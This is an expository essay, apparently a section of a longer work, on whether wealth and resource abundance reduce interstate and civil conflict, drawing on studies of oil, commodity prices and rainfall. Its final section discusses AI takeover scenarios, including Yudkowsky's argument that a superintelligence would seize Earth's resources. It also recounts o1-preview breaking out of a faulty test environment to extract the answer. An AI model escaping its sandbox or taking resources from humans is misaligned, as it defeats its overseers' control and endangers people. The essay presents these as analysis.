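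The useful information in this research comes from a small number of disputes, even though the samples are large. The years 1990 to 1992 alone supply 44,746 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year, but most of these pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, would never fight whatever their incomes. The effect of wealth is also hard to isolate because rich countries are so alike. Separating it from the effect of democracy requires rich dictatorships with open economies, and there are few of those. Separating it from the effect of American protection requires rich democracies outside the American alliances. Switzerland is one, but most of its neighbours are inside them.

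The effect of nuclear weapons is even harder to separate from that of wealth, because the weapons arrived just as the long post-war boom began. Causation may also run the other way, since peace lets countries grow rich and open their markets. The statistics can therefore show that wealth, open markets and democracy are correlated with peace, and can rule out some explanations of particular results, but they cannot show what would happen if every country became far richer than any in the sample.

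### What a conqueror can take

The explanation for the capitalist peace most relevant to abundance is that modern economies are hard to seize at a profit, as the political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in 2005. Multinational companies now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror captures only part of the supply chain. Conquest also drives away foreign investors, and people who are frightened and cannot travel or speak freely invent less. Brooks thought this applied mainly among the most advanced economies.

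Peter Liberman had reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He examined occupations of industrial societies, including Germany's rule over western Europe in the Second World War, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and found that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal. A modern economy produces far more than its people need to survive, and its railways, telephones and tax offices help the occupier as much as they helped the old government. But his cases predate the production networks that Brooks describes, and the occupiers were dictatorships or empires willing to use terror.

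A rough calculation shows what the two disagree about. Military planners often assume that an occupier needs 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents. To cover its costs, the occupier must then take a share of output equal to 0.02 times the yearly cost of a soldier, divided by yearly output per resident.

| Occupier | Occupied country | Cost per soldier | Output per resident | Share of output needed to break even |
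|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | $100,000 | $50,000 | 4% |
| Rich | Poor | $100,000 | $5,000 | 40% |
| Poor | Rich | $10,000 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Poor | Poor | $10,000 | $5,000 | 4% |

Liberman's evidence suggests that a rich country could profit from occupying another, since Germany took far more than 4 percent of French output during the war. Brooks would reply that output would collapse and that the occupier would lose trade and investment at home. The table also leaves out the cost of winning a war. If every figure rose a thousandfold, the shares in the last column would stay the same, so growth that raises all incomes together would not make occupation less profitable. In the table, the gap between a rich occupier and a poor target is what discourages conquest.

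The hardest fact for Brooks's explanation is that rich countries have also stopped conquering places whose wealth is easy to extract. Kuwait had about two million residents in 1990 and some of the world's largest oil reserves, so a garrison of 40,000 soldiers could in principle have held it for far less than the oil was worth. *Crude Calculations* (2021) attributes the decline of conquest to the conqueror's own productivity. A rich state gives up more output when it sends workers to occupy a foreign country, but its better equipment may let it send fewer of them. Suppose an oilfield brings in $5 billion a year and an occupier needs 100,000 soldiers to hold it. At $20,000 a soldier per year, the occupation costs $2 billion and is profitable. At $100,000 a soldier, it costs $10 billion and loses money unless better equipment cuts the force below 50,000. If cheap machines could guard the wells,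 the high cost of a rich country's labour would no longer deter conquest.

A state's sources of income also affect how much it wants land. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, distinguish states that live mainly off land rents, meaning income from owning land and the resources under it, from those that live mainly off producing goods and services. They link the historical decline of conquest to the spread of production-oriented states. Their account also explains why some governments still want territory even though conquest has become less profitable on average. The source of a state's wealth may therefore matter more than the amount, since a state that grows rich by selling minerals may still want more land, while one that grows equally rich by making software may not.

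The bargaining model assumes a disputed prize, but Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, asks why some rivals have anything to bargain over. Coe had worked in the American defence community, and he thought it implausible that the costs of war explained relations between the United States and its closest friends, because American policymakers did not think about those countries in that way. In his theory, the conflict of interest between two states depends on the benefits and costs of moving wealth from one economy to the other. If the economies are closely integrated and easily disrupted, coercing the partner also damages the coercer. States with such economies, similar in size and with highly representative governments, have little to fight over.

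Economic integration is more likely to keep the peace when the economies are similar in size. If two integrated economies each produce 1,000, a quarrel that cuts trade may cost each of them 50, which is more than either is likely to extract from the other. If one produces 1,000 and the other 15, the larger can threaten the smaller with ruin at little cost to itself. Growth that left one country far ahead of its partners could therefore undo this kind of peace while making all of them richer.

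### Oil near a border

Scholars have studied oil more closely than any other resource as a cause of wars between states. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, asked whether the location of oil matters as well as its presence. Their theory starts from the fact that wars often move borders only a short way.

Suppose two neighbouring countries are equally likely to win a war, the winner moves the border forward by 50 kilometres, and fighting costs each side 10. If one country has an oilfield worth 100 that lies 20 kilometres from the border and the other has none, the country without oil can expect to gain 40 by fighting (half of 100, minus 10), while the owner can expect to lose 60. The oil makes its owner more cautious, but one willing attacker is enough to start a war. If both have equal fields 20 kilometres from the border, each is as likely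 to lose its own field as to win the other's, so both expect to lose 10 and neither wants to fight. If one of those fields were 200 kilometres from the border instead, its owner could not lose it and would expect to gain 40 by attacking.

The theory therefore predicts more conflict when oil is close to the border, and when two oil-rich neighbours have oil at different distances from it. Caselli and colleagues tested this with new data on the distance from oilfields to the borders between pairs of countries. The presence and location of oil both strongly predicted conflicts after the Second World War. This is better evidence of causation than a comparison of rich and poor countries, because no government chose where the oil formed. Governments did choose some of the borders, though, and companies may avoid exploring where a war seems likely.

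The same logic applies to other valuable resources. A discovery that enriches two neighbours equally gives both something to lose in a war, but one that enriches only one of them, and that the other could seize, may start a war even though their combined wealth has grown. The owner could pay its neighbour to keep the peace, but as in Powell's model, it cannot credibly promise to keep paying.

Oil can also make the state that owns it more aggressive. The political scientist Jeff Colgan argued that oil income is most dangerous in the hands of revolutionary governments. Revolutions tend to bring risk-taking leaders to power, and oil money lets them buy weapons and silence opponents who might otherwise punish them for a failed war. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which attacked Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, is the clearest example. In 2013 Colgan estimated that oil had contributed to between a quarter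 and a half of wars between states since 1973. He counted many ways oil can lead to war, including foreign interference in oil states' civil wars, fights over shipping routes and the fear that one country would dominate the market. He thought people often exaggerate the danger of wars to seize oil reserves.

In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), Emily Meierding reviewed about a century of international conflicts and found no war that a state had started simply to take another's oil. Profiting from seized oil is difficult because fighting damages the wells, the population resists, other countries punish the aggressor and foreign companies hesitate to invest in stolen fields. Iraq faced most of these problems after it invaded Kuwait. An international coalition drove its troops out within seven months, and the retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 wells. Meierding argued that Saddam Hussein invaded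 largely because he feared that the United States was trying to bring down his regime.

She accepts that states have fought over oil during wars that had already begun. Germany advanced towards the oilfields of the Caucasus in 1942, and Japan seized the Dutch East Indies after the American embargo. Japan's case is hard to fit with her argument, because it widened its war partly to reach that oil. Whether this was an "oil war" depends on whether the attack on Pearl Harbor counts as the start of a new war or as the next stage of the one Japan was already fighting.

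Much of the disagreement about resource wars comes from how researchers classify wars. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) cites a 1921 study that found significant economic causes in 14 of the 20 major wars between 1878 and 1918. Lebow, by contrast, rarely found material interest among the motives he recorded. A war can have an economic cause even if the state that started it was not mainly seeking wealth. The Chaco War of 1932 to 1935 is also disputed. Paraguay won a region from Bolivia that people wrongly believed to be full of oil, but Meierding thinks oil had little to do with why the two countries fought.

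Coe attributes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which popular accounts often call an oil war as well, to the cost of arming rather than a fight over oil. He argues that this cost made the long standoff between the United States and Iraq after 1991 more expensive than a war, much as Powell argued about deterrence. Oil may still have mattered indirectly, by making Iraq rich enough to be worth containing.

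### When a resource runs out

These studies treat the value of a resource as given. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled how the temptation to seize a resource changes as it runs out. In their model, one country owns the whole stock of an exhaustible resource, such as oil, and sells it to another. Each year the buyer can arm and invade. If it invades, it captures a fraction of the remaining stock, with more arms capturing a larger fraction, and the war destroys the rest. Neither country can commit to future deals.

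The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price rise reduces consumption by about half a percent. The price must quadruple to halve consumption, so total spending doubles. When elasticity is below 1, a resource's total value therefore rises as its supply shrinks. With an elasticity of 2, halving the supply raises the price by only 41 percent, and total spending falls by 29 percent.

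The table applies this to a buyer that could capture 80 percent of the remaining stock. The value of its future purchases starts at 100 in each case. If the buyer invades, it avoids those payments but has less of the resource to use.

| Stock remaining | Future payments, elasticity 0.5 | Gain from invading, elasticity 0.5 | Future payments, elasticity 2 | Gain from invading, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
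| 100% | 100 | 75 | 100 | 79 |
| 50% | 200 | 150 | 71 | 56 |
| 25% | 400 | 300 | 50 | 39 |

If arming and fighting cost the buyer 120, it prefers trade while the stock is full. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would do better to invade once less than 62.5 percent of the stock remains, but with an elasticity of 2 it always does better to keep buying. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, a buyer that would capture less than half the stock never gains from invading, because it loses more from the destruction than it gains from free oil.

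Oil falls in the dangerous range. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates that put the elasticity of demand for oil between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run.

Private ownership can make the problem worse when many competing companies own the oil, because each ignores the effect of its own sales on the risk of invasion. Once they expect an invasion, they pump faster to sell the oil before they lose it, which makes it scarce sooner and brings the invasion closer. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If nothing limits how fast companies can pump, war begins immediately.

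A government that controls its oil industry can sometimes prevent war by slowing extraction, so that seizing the oil doesn't become too tempting. But government control can also cause a war that a free market would have avoided. Because the government cannot bind itself to a long-term contract, the buyer must stay armed every year to get good terms. The seller pays for those arms by offering a deal good enough to make up for their cost. If this costs too much, war becomes cheaper than continued trade.

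In this model, abundance can reduce the incentive to invade as long as demand stays the same. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the stock halves the gain from invading, from 75 to 37.5. Technology that makes a resource plentiful, or replaces it, should therefore make its owners safer. But a larger economy has higher demand for oil, copper or land at any given price, which pushes the value of the stock back up. General abundance can thus make a particular input scarce and its owner a target.

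The War of the Pacific shows that growing demand can make a resource worth fighting over and that new technology can later reduce its value. Chile fought Bolivia and Peru between 1879 and 1884 for control of mineral deposits whose value had risen as farming expanded and farmers around the world used them as fertiliser. Chile's victory increased its treasury by 900 percent, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. A few decades later, chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, and the deposits lost much of their value.

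The model rests on historical examples like this one, not on a statistical test. It also leaves out the possibility that the seller arms, a third country steps in, or the buyer switches to another supplier, any of which would make war less likely. The obstacles Meierding lists are among the reasons oil buyers have so rarely done what the model predicts, even when prices were high.

### Conflicts between states in 2025 and 2026

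The world economy is more than ten times as large as it was in 1950, yet there were more conflicts between states in 2025 than in any other year since 1946, when the data begin. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), from the main research programme that tracks armed conflict, counted eight, up from two in 2023. It includes only conflicts that kill at least 25 people in battle in a year. The eight included Russia's war against Ukraine and the fighting between India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and Israel and Syria.

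Including civil wars, Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, also a record, and 13 of them killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but puts the death toll at more than 255,000. It also reports that several dormant border disputes turned violent. The counts vary with the definitions. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* lists only six conflicts between states in 2025, including clashes between Cambodia and Thailand and between Afghanistan and Pakistan, but that was also double the year before.

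These figures count against the hope that global economic growth will calm rivalries between states, since the record came in the world's richest year up to then. They do not show that wealth causes war. The number of independent states has more than doubled since 1946, so many more pairs could fight, and the rise from two to eight involves small numbers. The figures are also consistent with the capitalist peace, which concerns pairs of developed countries, since none of the conflicts named here was between two rich democracies.

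The war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle deaths that year. Russia already had more land than any other country and some of the largest gas reserves, so a shortage of either is a poor explanation for its invasion.

Rich countries still seek territory. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the American presidency, Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic force to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal, saying, "We need them for economic security." Greenland belongs to Denmark, a rich democracy and an American ally. A year later Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and other European countries that opposed an American takeover, but within days he dropped the threat and said the United States would not use force. Denmark's alliance and trade with the United States did not prevent the demand, though they may have helped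 keep the dispute from becoming violent. The case fits Coe's condition about size well, since the American economy is more than 60 times as large as Denmark's.

The United States used force in Venezuela, which has the world's largest proven oil reserves. In January 2026 American troops captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, whom American prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking. Trump then said that American oil companies would go in and rebuild the country's oil industry. The operation removed a hostile leader as well as opening the way to the oil, so it fits Gartzke's account, in which rich states intervene far from home over who governs. The United States was already the world's largest oil producer, so a fuel shortage does not explain the operation.

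## Scarcity and windfalls inside countries

Most armed conflicts take place inside countries, usually between a government and one or more armed groups. Those groups need recruits who could be earning a living some other way, so income has two opposite effects on violence.

People who join an armed group give up the wages they could have earned, which economists call the opportunity cost of fighting. When wages rise, recruits become harder to find. But a richer region also has more for armed groups to steal or tax, which makes fighting more rewarding. Dube and Vargas (2013) call this the rapacity effect in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*.

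### Whose income rises

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008) argue in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* that the balance depends on who receives the extra income. If the price of a labour-intensive crop rises, farms expand and compete for workers, so wages rise and armed groups lose recruits. A higher oil price has the reverse effect. Oilfields need expensive equipment and few workers, so most of the gain goes to the owners. Wages may even fall as investment moves from farming to oil.

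In their model, as Dube and Vargas set it out, there are L workers, and F of them fight instead of working. The fighters steal a fraction S of everything the economy produces. S rises with F, though each extra fighter adds less than the one before. If w is the wage and R is the total income from capital, the economy produces R + w(L − F). People switch between working and fighting until a fighter's share of the loot equals what a worker has left after the theft:

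S × [R + w(L − F)] / F = (1 − S) × w

This simplifies to

F / S = L + R / w.

The number of fighters therefore depends on capital income relative to the wage, not on the country's total wealth. Suppose there are 100 workers, capital income equals what all 100 could earn in wages, and F fighters can steal 2√F percent of output. Then 16 people fight and steal 8 percent of output. Doubling capital income alone raises the number of fighters to 36, and doubling the wage alone lowers it to 9. If both rise a thousandfold, 16 people still fight.

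The result holds only if fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the rest of the economy does, which is true of fighting by young men with rifles but not of fighting by an air force.

### Coffee, oil and mines

Colombia is a good place to test the theory because it exported both coffee and oil during a long civil war between the government, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries. Dube and Vargas compared about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. No municipality can affect the world price of coffee, so if violence rises in coffee-growing places relative to others when that price falls, the price is the likely cause.

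In the 2008 draft of their article, Dube and Vargas estimated that a 68 percent fall in coffee prices between 1997 and 2003 led to 4 percent more guerrilla attacks, 7 percent more paramilitary attacks and 6 percent more casualties in the average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. Oil prices had the opposite effect. When they rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13 percent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 percent in the average municipality that transported oil.

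The evidence on wages and public money fits the two mechanisms. The coffee slump lowered rural wages, and paramilitary groups reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. The oil boom raised local governments' revenue, and armed groups took some of it. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of the towns' budgets. Thieves also drilled so many holes in Colombia's main oil pipeline that people called it "the flute". This theft may help explain why the effect was larger along the transport routes.

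Coffee and oil differ in many ways, so Dube and Vargas also looked at six other exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco went with less violence, while higher prices for coal and gold went with more. They also checked whether ruined coffee farmers had turned to coca, the raw material of cocaine, which armed groups fight over. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee region.

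The coffee effect in the draft is modest, since a two-thirds fall in the price of a major crop raised each kind of violence by less than a tenth. The method also measures only differences between places. If armed groups moved fighters from quiet regions to oil towns, violence would rise there relative to the rest of the country even if the national total stayed the same.

Mines have had a larger effect in Africa. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This mine is mine!*, divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and followed them from 1997 to 2010. Violence increased in squares with active mines when the world price of their mineral rose. They estimated that the rise in mineral prices over the period could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries. They also found that armed groups fought more widely after gaining control of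 a mining area. Income from captured mines can therefore pay for further fighting, much as winning one resource gives an advantage in later fights in Mehlum and Moene's contest model.

### Weaker results across countries

These studies compare places within countries or small areas of a continent. Comparisons of whole countries have given weaker results. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars shorter and less deadly, though the effect was weak. These results count against the idea that rebels start wars to capture a government's growing revenue. They fit better with the idea that governments use the money to fight rebels more effectively and that better-paid people have less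 reason to keep fighting.

Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect little effect on conflict. Morgan and Reinhardt (2014), in *Commodity Price Volatility and Civil Conflict*, argue that when both sides can see that one has gained an advantage, the other should offer concessions, and peace should hold. A government whose oil revenue doubles can afford to pay a rebellious province more. As in Fearon's model, a larger prize is dangerous only when something stops the two sides from dividing it.

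Antonio Ciccone thinks Bazzi and Blattman missed a real effect because of how they measured prices. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (2025), he used their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. To measure how world prices affect a country, researchers build an index that averages the prices of its exports, giving more weight to the goods it exports most. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights every year. Suppose coffee has doubled in price over the years, and unrest then drives farmers to abandon it. The weight on coffee falls, so the country's index falls too, even if world prices don't change during the unrest.

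Using fixed weights, Ciccone found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices (a typical swing) cut the chance of a civil war starting by about 30 percent. With updated weights, the estimates were generally less than half as large, and chance could explain them. Fixed weights are better here because they separate changes in price from changes in what people produce. The result covers only farm products, and Ciccone's estimates for minerals, metals, oil and gas together mostly showed no clear effect.

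*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) is the broadest summary. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin searched more than 3,300 studies and kept 46 that could plausibly separate the effect of world prices from other causes. In the 2020 draft, they put 88 estimates from these studies on a common scale, where an effect of 0.01 means that a price rise of one standard deviation raises conflict by 0.01 standard deviations.

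| Type of commodity | Number of estimates | Average effect in these studies | Average if the true effect varies between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals from small-scale mining | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mining | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Several types combined | 10 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| All types | 88 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

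Commodity prices had no overall effect on conflict, because the effects of different commodities cancelled out. Higher prices for farm products reduced conflict, and higher prices for oil and gas increased it, as Dal Bó and Dal Bó predicted. Diamonds and gold that people dig by hand provide many jobs but are easy to steal and carry, and on balance higher prices for them led to slightly more conflict.

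The estimates look tiny, but commodity prices can change a lot. Blair and colleagues estimate that a 190 percent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent. The result for oil is the steadiest in the table. The result for farm products is less certain, because chance could explain the smaller figure of −0.009. The effect may also differ between crops. Higher banana prices, for example, made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, which employ fewer people per unit of output.

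Bazzi and Blattman suspected in their 2011 working paper that journals had distorted the whole field by favouring striking findings. Blair and colleagues, who also included unpublished papers, looked for signs of this bias and found none.

The location of a resource matters as well as its type. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries which found that rising oil prices worsened conflict in countries with onshore oil and eased it in countries with offshore oil. Rebels can reach a pipeline much more easily than a drilling platform, while the government collects revenue from both.

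### Lasting wealth and bad years

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, and civil wars tend to follow falls in income. Poor people have little to lose by fighting, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, showed that this explains only the second pattern. In a permanently poor country, fighters give up little, but they also have little to win. A bad year lowers what they give up and leaves the long-term prize as large as before.

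In a simple example, two groups each earn 10 a year from their land, and each values a year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. Peace is then worth 100 to each group. Either can attack by surprise, which gives it a 55 percent chance of taking all the land for good. The war wipes out this year's income for both, and the loser gets nothing. The income from all the land from next year on is worth 180 today, so attacking is worth 0.55 × 180 = 99, slightly less than peace.

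| Situation | Each group's income this year | Each group's income in later years | Value of peace | Value of attacking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 10 | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| One bad harvest | 5 | 10 | 95 | 99 |
| Permanently half as rich | 5 | 5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| Permanently a thousand times richer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Tenfold growth starting next year | 10 | 100 | 910 | 990 |

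A bad harvest leads to war, but permanent poverty does not. No payment between the groups can prevent war in the bad year, because each group would want at least 99 to refrain from attacking, or 198 in total, and peace is worth only 190 to the two together. This is the first-strike problem that Fearon described.

As in earlier examples, making both groups a thousand times richer changes nothing, so a rich country whose harvest halved would face the same danger as a poor one. In the last row, both groups expect to become much richer soon, so they have little to lose today compared with what they could win. The promise of abundance therefore has the same effect as a bad harvest, though in this example the danger passes once the growth has arrived, if the wealth lasts. A similar danger arises in Powell's model of shifting power when future income is far larger than present income.

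*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti, 2004) provides the best-known evidence that bad years cause fighting. War also damages economies, so simply comparing growth and conflict cannot show which came first. The paper therefore uses changes in rainfall, which war does not affect, to isolate changes in economic growth in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. When growth fell by five percentage points, the likelihood of conflict in the following year rose by half. The effect was about the same in the richer countries in the group as in the poorer ones, as one would expect from Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument.

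The finding that low rainfall leads to civil war has not held up well. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone (2011) pointed out that the original analysis used the change in rainfall from one year to the next, so a year could look like a drought simply because the year before was unusually wet. He found that conflict tended to follow two years after heavy rain, the opposite of what the theory implies, and that in the latest data conflict was unrelated to rainfall. His own work on farm prices now gives better support to the idea that bad years trigger wars.

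Price studies are an imperfect test of the theory, however. A six-year coffee slump lowers both wages and the value of coffee land, so it reduces what people give up by fighting and also what they could win. If the theory is right, a price change that everyone expected to be brief would have a stronger effect.

Poor countries have more civil wars partly because war makes countries poor. Poor governments also have weak armies and police, and cannot control remote areas. Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol reported in 2010 that the link between poverty and civil war disappears once researchers allow for lasting differences between countries, including their colonial history. If strong government protects rich countries, wealth prevents civil war partly by making rebellion hopeless. Wealth would do much less to prevent conflict between two equally strong rivals, since both could buy more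 force.

### Shortage as a cause of violence

Higher food prices can be a windfall for some people and a shortage for others. *Food fights*, an article from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, reports that when world food prices rise, large-scale battles over land and territory become rarer in Africa's farming areas and more common in its cities, where people have to buy their food. Conflict over the food itself, such as theft and looting, becomes more common in both.

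In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that shortages of farmland, fresh water, forests and fish would cause increasing violence, mostly inside poor countries. He thought scarcity arises when people use up or degrade a resource, when population growth spreads it more thinly, or when a powerful group takes it for itself. The last of these matters most for a rich world, because it can deprive people of a resource even when there is plenty of it.

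Nils Petter Gleditsch, a peace researcher, objected in 1998 that this work relied on case studies of places where violence had already broken out. Many countries are short of water or land and remain peaceful, and a study that leaves them out cannot show that shortage leads to war. He also thought the work neglected politics and economics. In 2008 Ole Magnus Theisen could not reproduce the main statistical finding supporting the scarcity thesis, and found that poverty and badly functioning institutions predicted civil conflict much better than resource scarcity did.

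Research on climate has led to a similar dispute. Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies in 2013 and estimated that each shift of one standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall raised conflict between groups by 14 percent. Halvard Buhaug and 25 colleagues replied that the review's studies were badly chosen and that the effects it combined were not comparable. When they corrected some of these problems, the results were inconclusive. In 2019 a panel of 11 experts from both camps estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They considered low economic development and weak governments much more important.

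The clearest evidence that scarcity leads to violence comes from people who had no governments. Mark Allen and colleagues (2016) studied thousands of skeletons of hunter-gatherers buried in central California between about 1,500 and 230 years ago. They asked whether violence was more common where food was scarce, or where societies were more complex and leaders could push people into fighting. They estimated each area's food supply from satellite measurements of plant growth, and used anthropologists' records to judge how complex each society was.

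Wounds from sharp weapons, the most common injury from violence, were more frequent where plants grew poorly, and plant growth predicted them better than the complexity of a society did. Blows to the skull were related to neither. The satellite data measure modern plant growth, which may differ from what these people lived on. The study also compares places, so it cannot show that violence rose when a particular group ran short of food.

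This seems to contradict the argument that permanent poverty reduces both what people give up by fighting and what they can win. The difference may be that people need a fixed minimum of food to survive. Suppose a family needs 10 units to get through the winter. If it has 8, it will starve unless it raids its neighbours, so even a raid with a 40 percent chance of success improves its prospects. If it has 12, it can survive without raiding, so the same raid only puts it in danger. Hirshleifer's condition that everyone must have enough to survive relies on the same kind of threshold.

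If that is right, abundance can end this kind of violence, but only the first few units help. A family with 100 units is no less likely to raid for food than a family with 20, because neither needs to. Governments of rich countries passed this point long ago, so more wealth would not have the same effect on them.

### If AI income resembles oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI will affect societies more like oil than like earlier labour-saving machines. Developing it takes enormous amounts of capital, a few companies and states will probably control it, and its owners will not need ordinary people to earn money from it. Drago and Laine compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government gains much more from educating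 its people and keeping them healthy if it lives on taxes from workers than if it lives on oil or on taxes from AI companies.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model shows how this could lead to violence. If AI raises capital income and lowers wages, there is more to seize and fighters give up less pay. In the example with 100 workers, all of them would do better by raiding once capital income reached four times what the whole workforce could earn. The country would be far richer, but its new wealth would increase conflict, as oil wealth does, rather than reduce it, as coffee income does.

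Drago and Laine do not make this prediction themselves. They expect rulers to neglect their citizens, which need not lead to war. They also point out that the effects of oil wealth have varied widely between countries. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, a little over $8,000. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has built a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil.

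How a government shares the money could also change the incentive to fight. A payment that people would lose by joining an armed group gives them a reason not to join, as a wage does. A government could fund such a payment from taxes on AI companies, if it had a reason to. Countries that already tax and spend well may therefore avoid the worst of the problem, but most of the evidence on oil and conflict comes from poorer and less stable countries. The countries in Blair and colleagues' sample were on average 40 percent as rich as the world as a whole.

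The comparison is weakest on who does the fighting, which matters most for conflict. Coffee prices affect violence in Colombia because armed groups there need people. If machines did the fighting, low wages would no longer supply recruits, and the condition behind Dal Bó and Dal Bó's result would fail. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as in the economy. A government with such an army would have less to fear from a rebellion by unemployed citizens, and less reason to share its wealth to prevent one. The remaining threat would come from rivals who could also afford machines, such as another state or a faction inside the government that wanted control of the AI income.

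## Whether AI systems would settle for a share

AI systems that run factories and armies could develop goals of their own that conflict with those of humans or other AIs. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often argue that this would not lead to a fight, because the solar system is so large that superintelligent AIs could get all they wanted elsewhere and would leave Earth alone.

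### The price of Earth's sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superintelligence could kill everyone, argues in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024) that vast resources would not by themselves lead a superintelligence to spare Earth. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light. Leaving a gap to keep Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion. Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, and however rich he was, he would do so only if he wanted to.

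An AI collecting the Sun's energy would lose very little by leaving a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth, but it would gain slightly by filling the gap, so it would fill it. This conclusion assumes that the AI can always use more energy, doesn't care whether humans survive, can't get anything from humans worth more than the light, and faces no risk in taking it. People who expect AI to spare Earth deny at least one of these assumptions.

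An AI that learned from human writing, and whose developers wanted it to be considerate, might care about humans a little. That could be enough for it to leave Earth its sunlight, because it would lose so little by doing so. If the AI has logarithmic utility, giving up Earth's light would lose it less than a billionth of the utility it would gain by doubling its energy.

Yudkowsky answers that if developers could make an AI care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain the whole population. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 0.05 percent if farming wasted 99 percent of the light. Even an AI with no resources beyond Earth could spare that much. He is right that human survival depends mostly on whether the AI cares about humans, but an AI with more resources would need to care less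 to spare them, and a faint concern may be easier to produce than a strong one. However, an AI that merely liked having humans around might keep a few thousand and use the rest of the planet for something else.

Others expect the AI to trade with humans instead of taking what they have, because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia can make both hot dogs and buns with less labour than Sylvania, but if both countries want 30 of each, trade cuts Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. A superintelligence could likewise gain by trading with people who are worse than it is at everything.

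But the principle of comparative advantage compares trading with living apart, and leaves out the option of seizing the other side's land. Suppose a field yields 10 a year under a human farmer, who needs 4 to live, and 100 a year under the AI's machines. The AI can get at most 6 by trading with the farmer and 100 by taking the field. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses. After cars arrived, many horses' work was worth less than their feed, and their owners sent them to glue factories. Trade protects humans only while they have something that the AI can't get more easily without them. That may be true for some years, as long as humans run the power plants and chip factories.

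An AI with satiable goals would have no use for the extra light. Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would be content with such an AI. He thinks that if OpenAI built one that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AIs on increasingly hard problems makes them more tenacious. In 2024, testers asked OpenAI's o1-preview model to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a way into the system running the test, and started the program with a command that printed the answer.

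An AI can be tenacious without having limitless goals, though. The model went to great lengths to get one short piece of text. Stockfish, a chess program that Yudkowsky also cites, fights for every pawn, but only to win the game. His argument about companies is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what a typical AI is like. If developers keep building new AIs, one with limitless goals is enough to claim the light that the others leave.

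An AI whose goals can be fully satisfied may not stay harmless either. Yudkowsky points out that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build another AI that isn't lazy. An AI that needed only one power plant might also want to be certain of keeping it, and could always use more resources to guard it.

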